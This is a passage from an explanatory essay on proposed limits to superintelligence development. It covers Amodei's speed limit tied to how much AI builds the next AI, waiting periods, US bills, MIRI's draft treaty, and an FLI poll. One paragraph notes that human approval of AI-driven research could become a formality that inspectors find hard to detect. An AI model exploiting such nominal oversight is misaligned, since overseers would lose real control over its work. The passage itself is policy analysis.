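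Amodei's speed limit depends instead on how much AI contributes to building the next AI. This is closer to what people fear about an intelligence explosion, and the limit could apply before a superintelligence existed. But it is hard to decide where to set it. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, but people still choose goals and approve results. A company could formally keep them in those roles while they approved whatever the AI suggested. An inspector would have to work inside the company for some time to tell whether people were still making the decisions.

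A waiting period also limits only how often AI can improve itself, not how much it improves each time. Even if training were instant, a 90-day wait would allow about four rounds of improvement a year, compared with 26 for a 14-day wait, but four very large improvements could still be more dangerous than 26 small ones.

The most workable rule would probably combine these measures, and it would not require officials to decide whether a system was superintelligent. Inspectors would choose which projects to visit based on how much computing each one used, and a project would have to stop or could continue depending on tests during training and evidence about automated research.

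### Who could change the limits

Any such limit will need frequent revision. Aguilera Briones argues that whoever defines AGI also influences when regulation begins, so people should ask who may write, certify and revise the definition. Under the Risk Evaluation Act, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new threshold, but Congress would have to pass a law approving it. If that took two years, and methods kept improving threefold a year, the threshold would by then be nine times too high. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the Ban Act would let the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence decide which AI counts as "advanced". This would be much faster but would give one official a great deal of power over an industry.

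As a compromise, MIRI's draft treaty would let its director-general change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gave most decisions to a majority of a fifteen-member council. Its drafters say that they are not policymakers, that their thresholds are guesses, and that their definition of AI might be broad enough to include spellcheckers.

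None of the three is close to taking effect. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, unless it passes them first. Democrats will then control both houses, but Wilkins is unsure whether moderate Democrats would support the Ban Act. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues for light regulation and points out that any AI law would also have to survive a presidential veto. A treaty seems even further away, since Trump has rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). Amodei notes a more hopeful sign, a hotline the White House has set up with China for reporting AI incidents.

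### What the public wants

The Future of Life Institute published a survey of 2,000 American adults alongside its Statement in October 2025. It found that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent supported the status quo, as thezvi also reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. With a random sample of that size, the margin of error on the 64 per cent would be about two points.

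The wording is a bigger source of uncertainty than the sample. The 64 per cent includes people who would never allow superhuman AI and people who would welcome it once someone had proved it safe, and these groups would disagree about a permanent ban. Few people would want to say they favour building something before it is safe. Respondents might also have answered differently if the question had mentioned delays to new medicines, or the chance that China would continue development. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, which is another reason to want a similar result from a neutral pollster.

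The survey is still good evidence that few Americans want companies to build superintelligence as fast as they can. It is much weaker evidence that most would accept inspections of data centres, limits on research and the threat of military strikes, all of which MIRI considers necessary to stop the companies.
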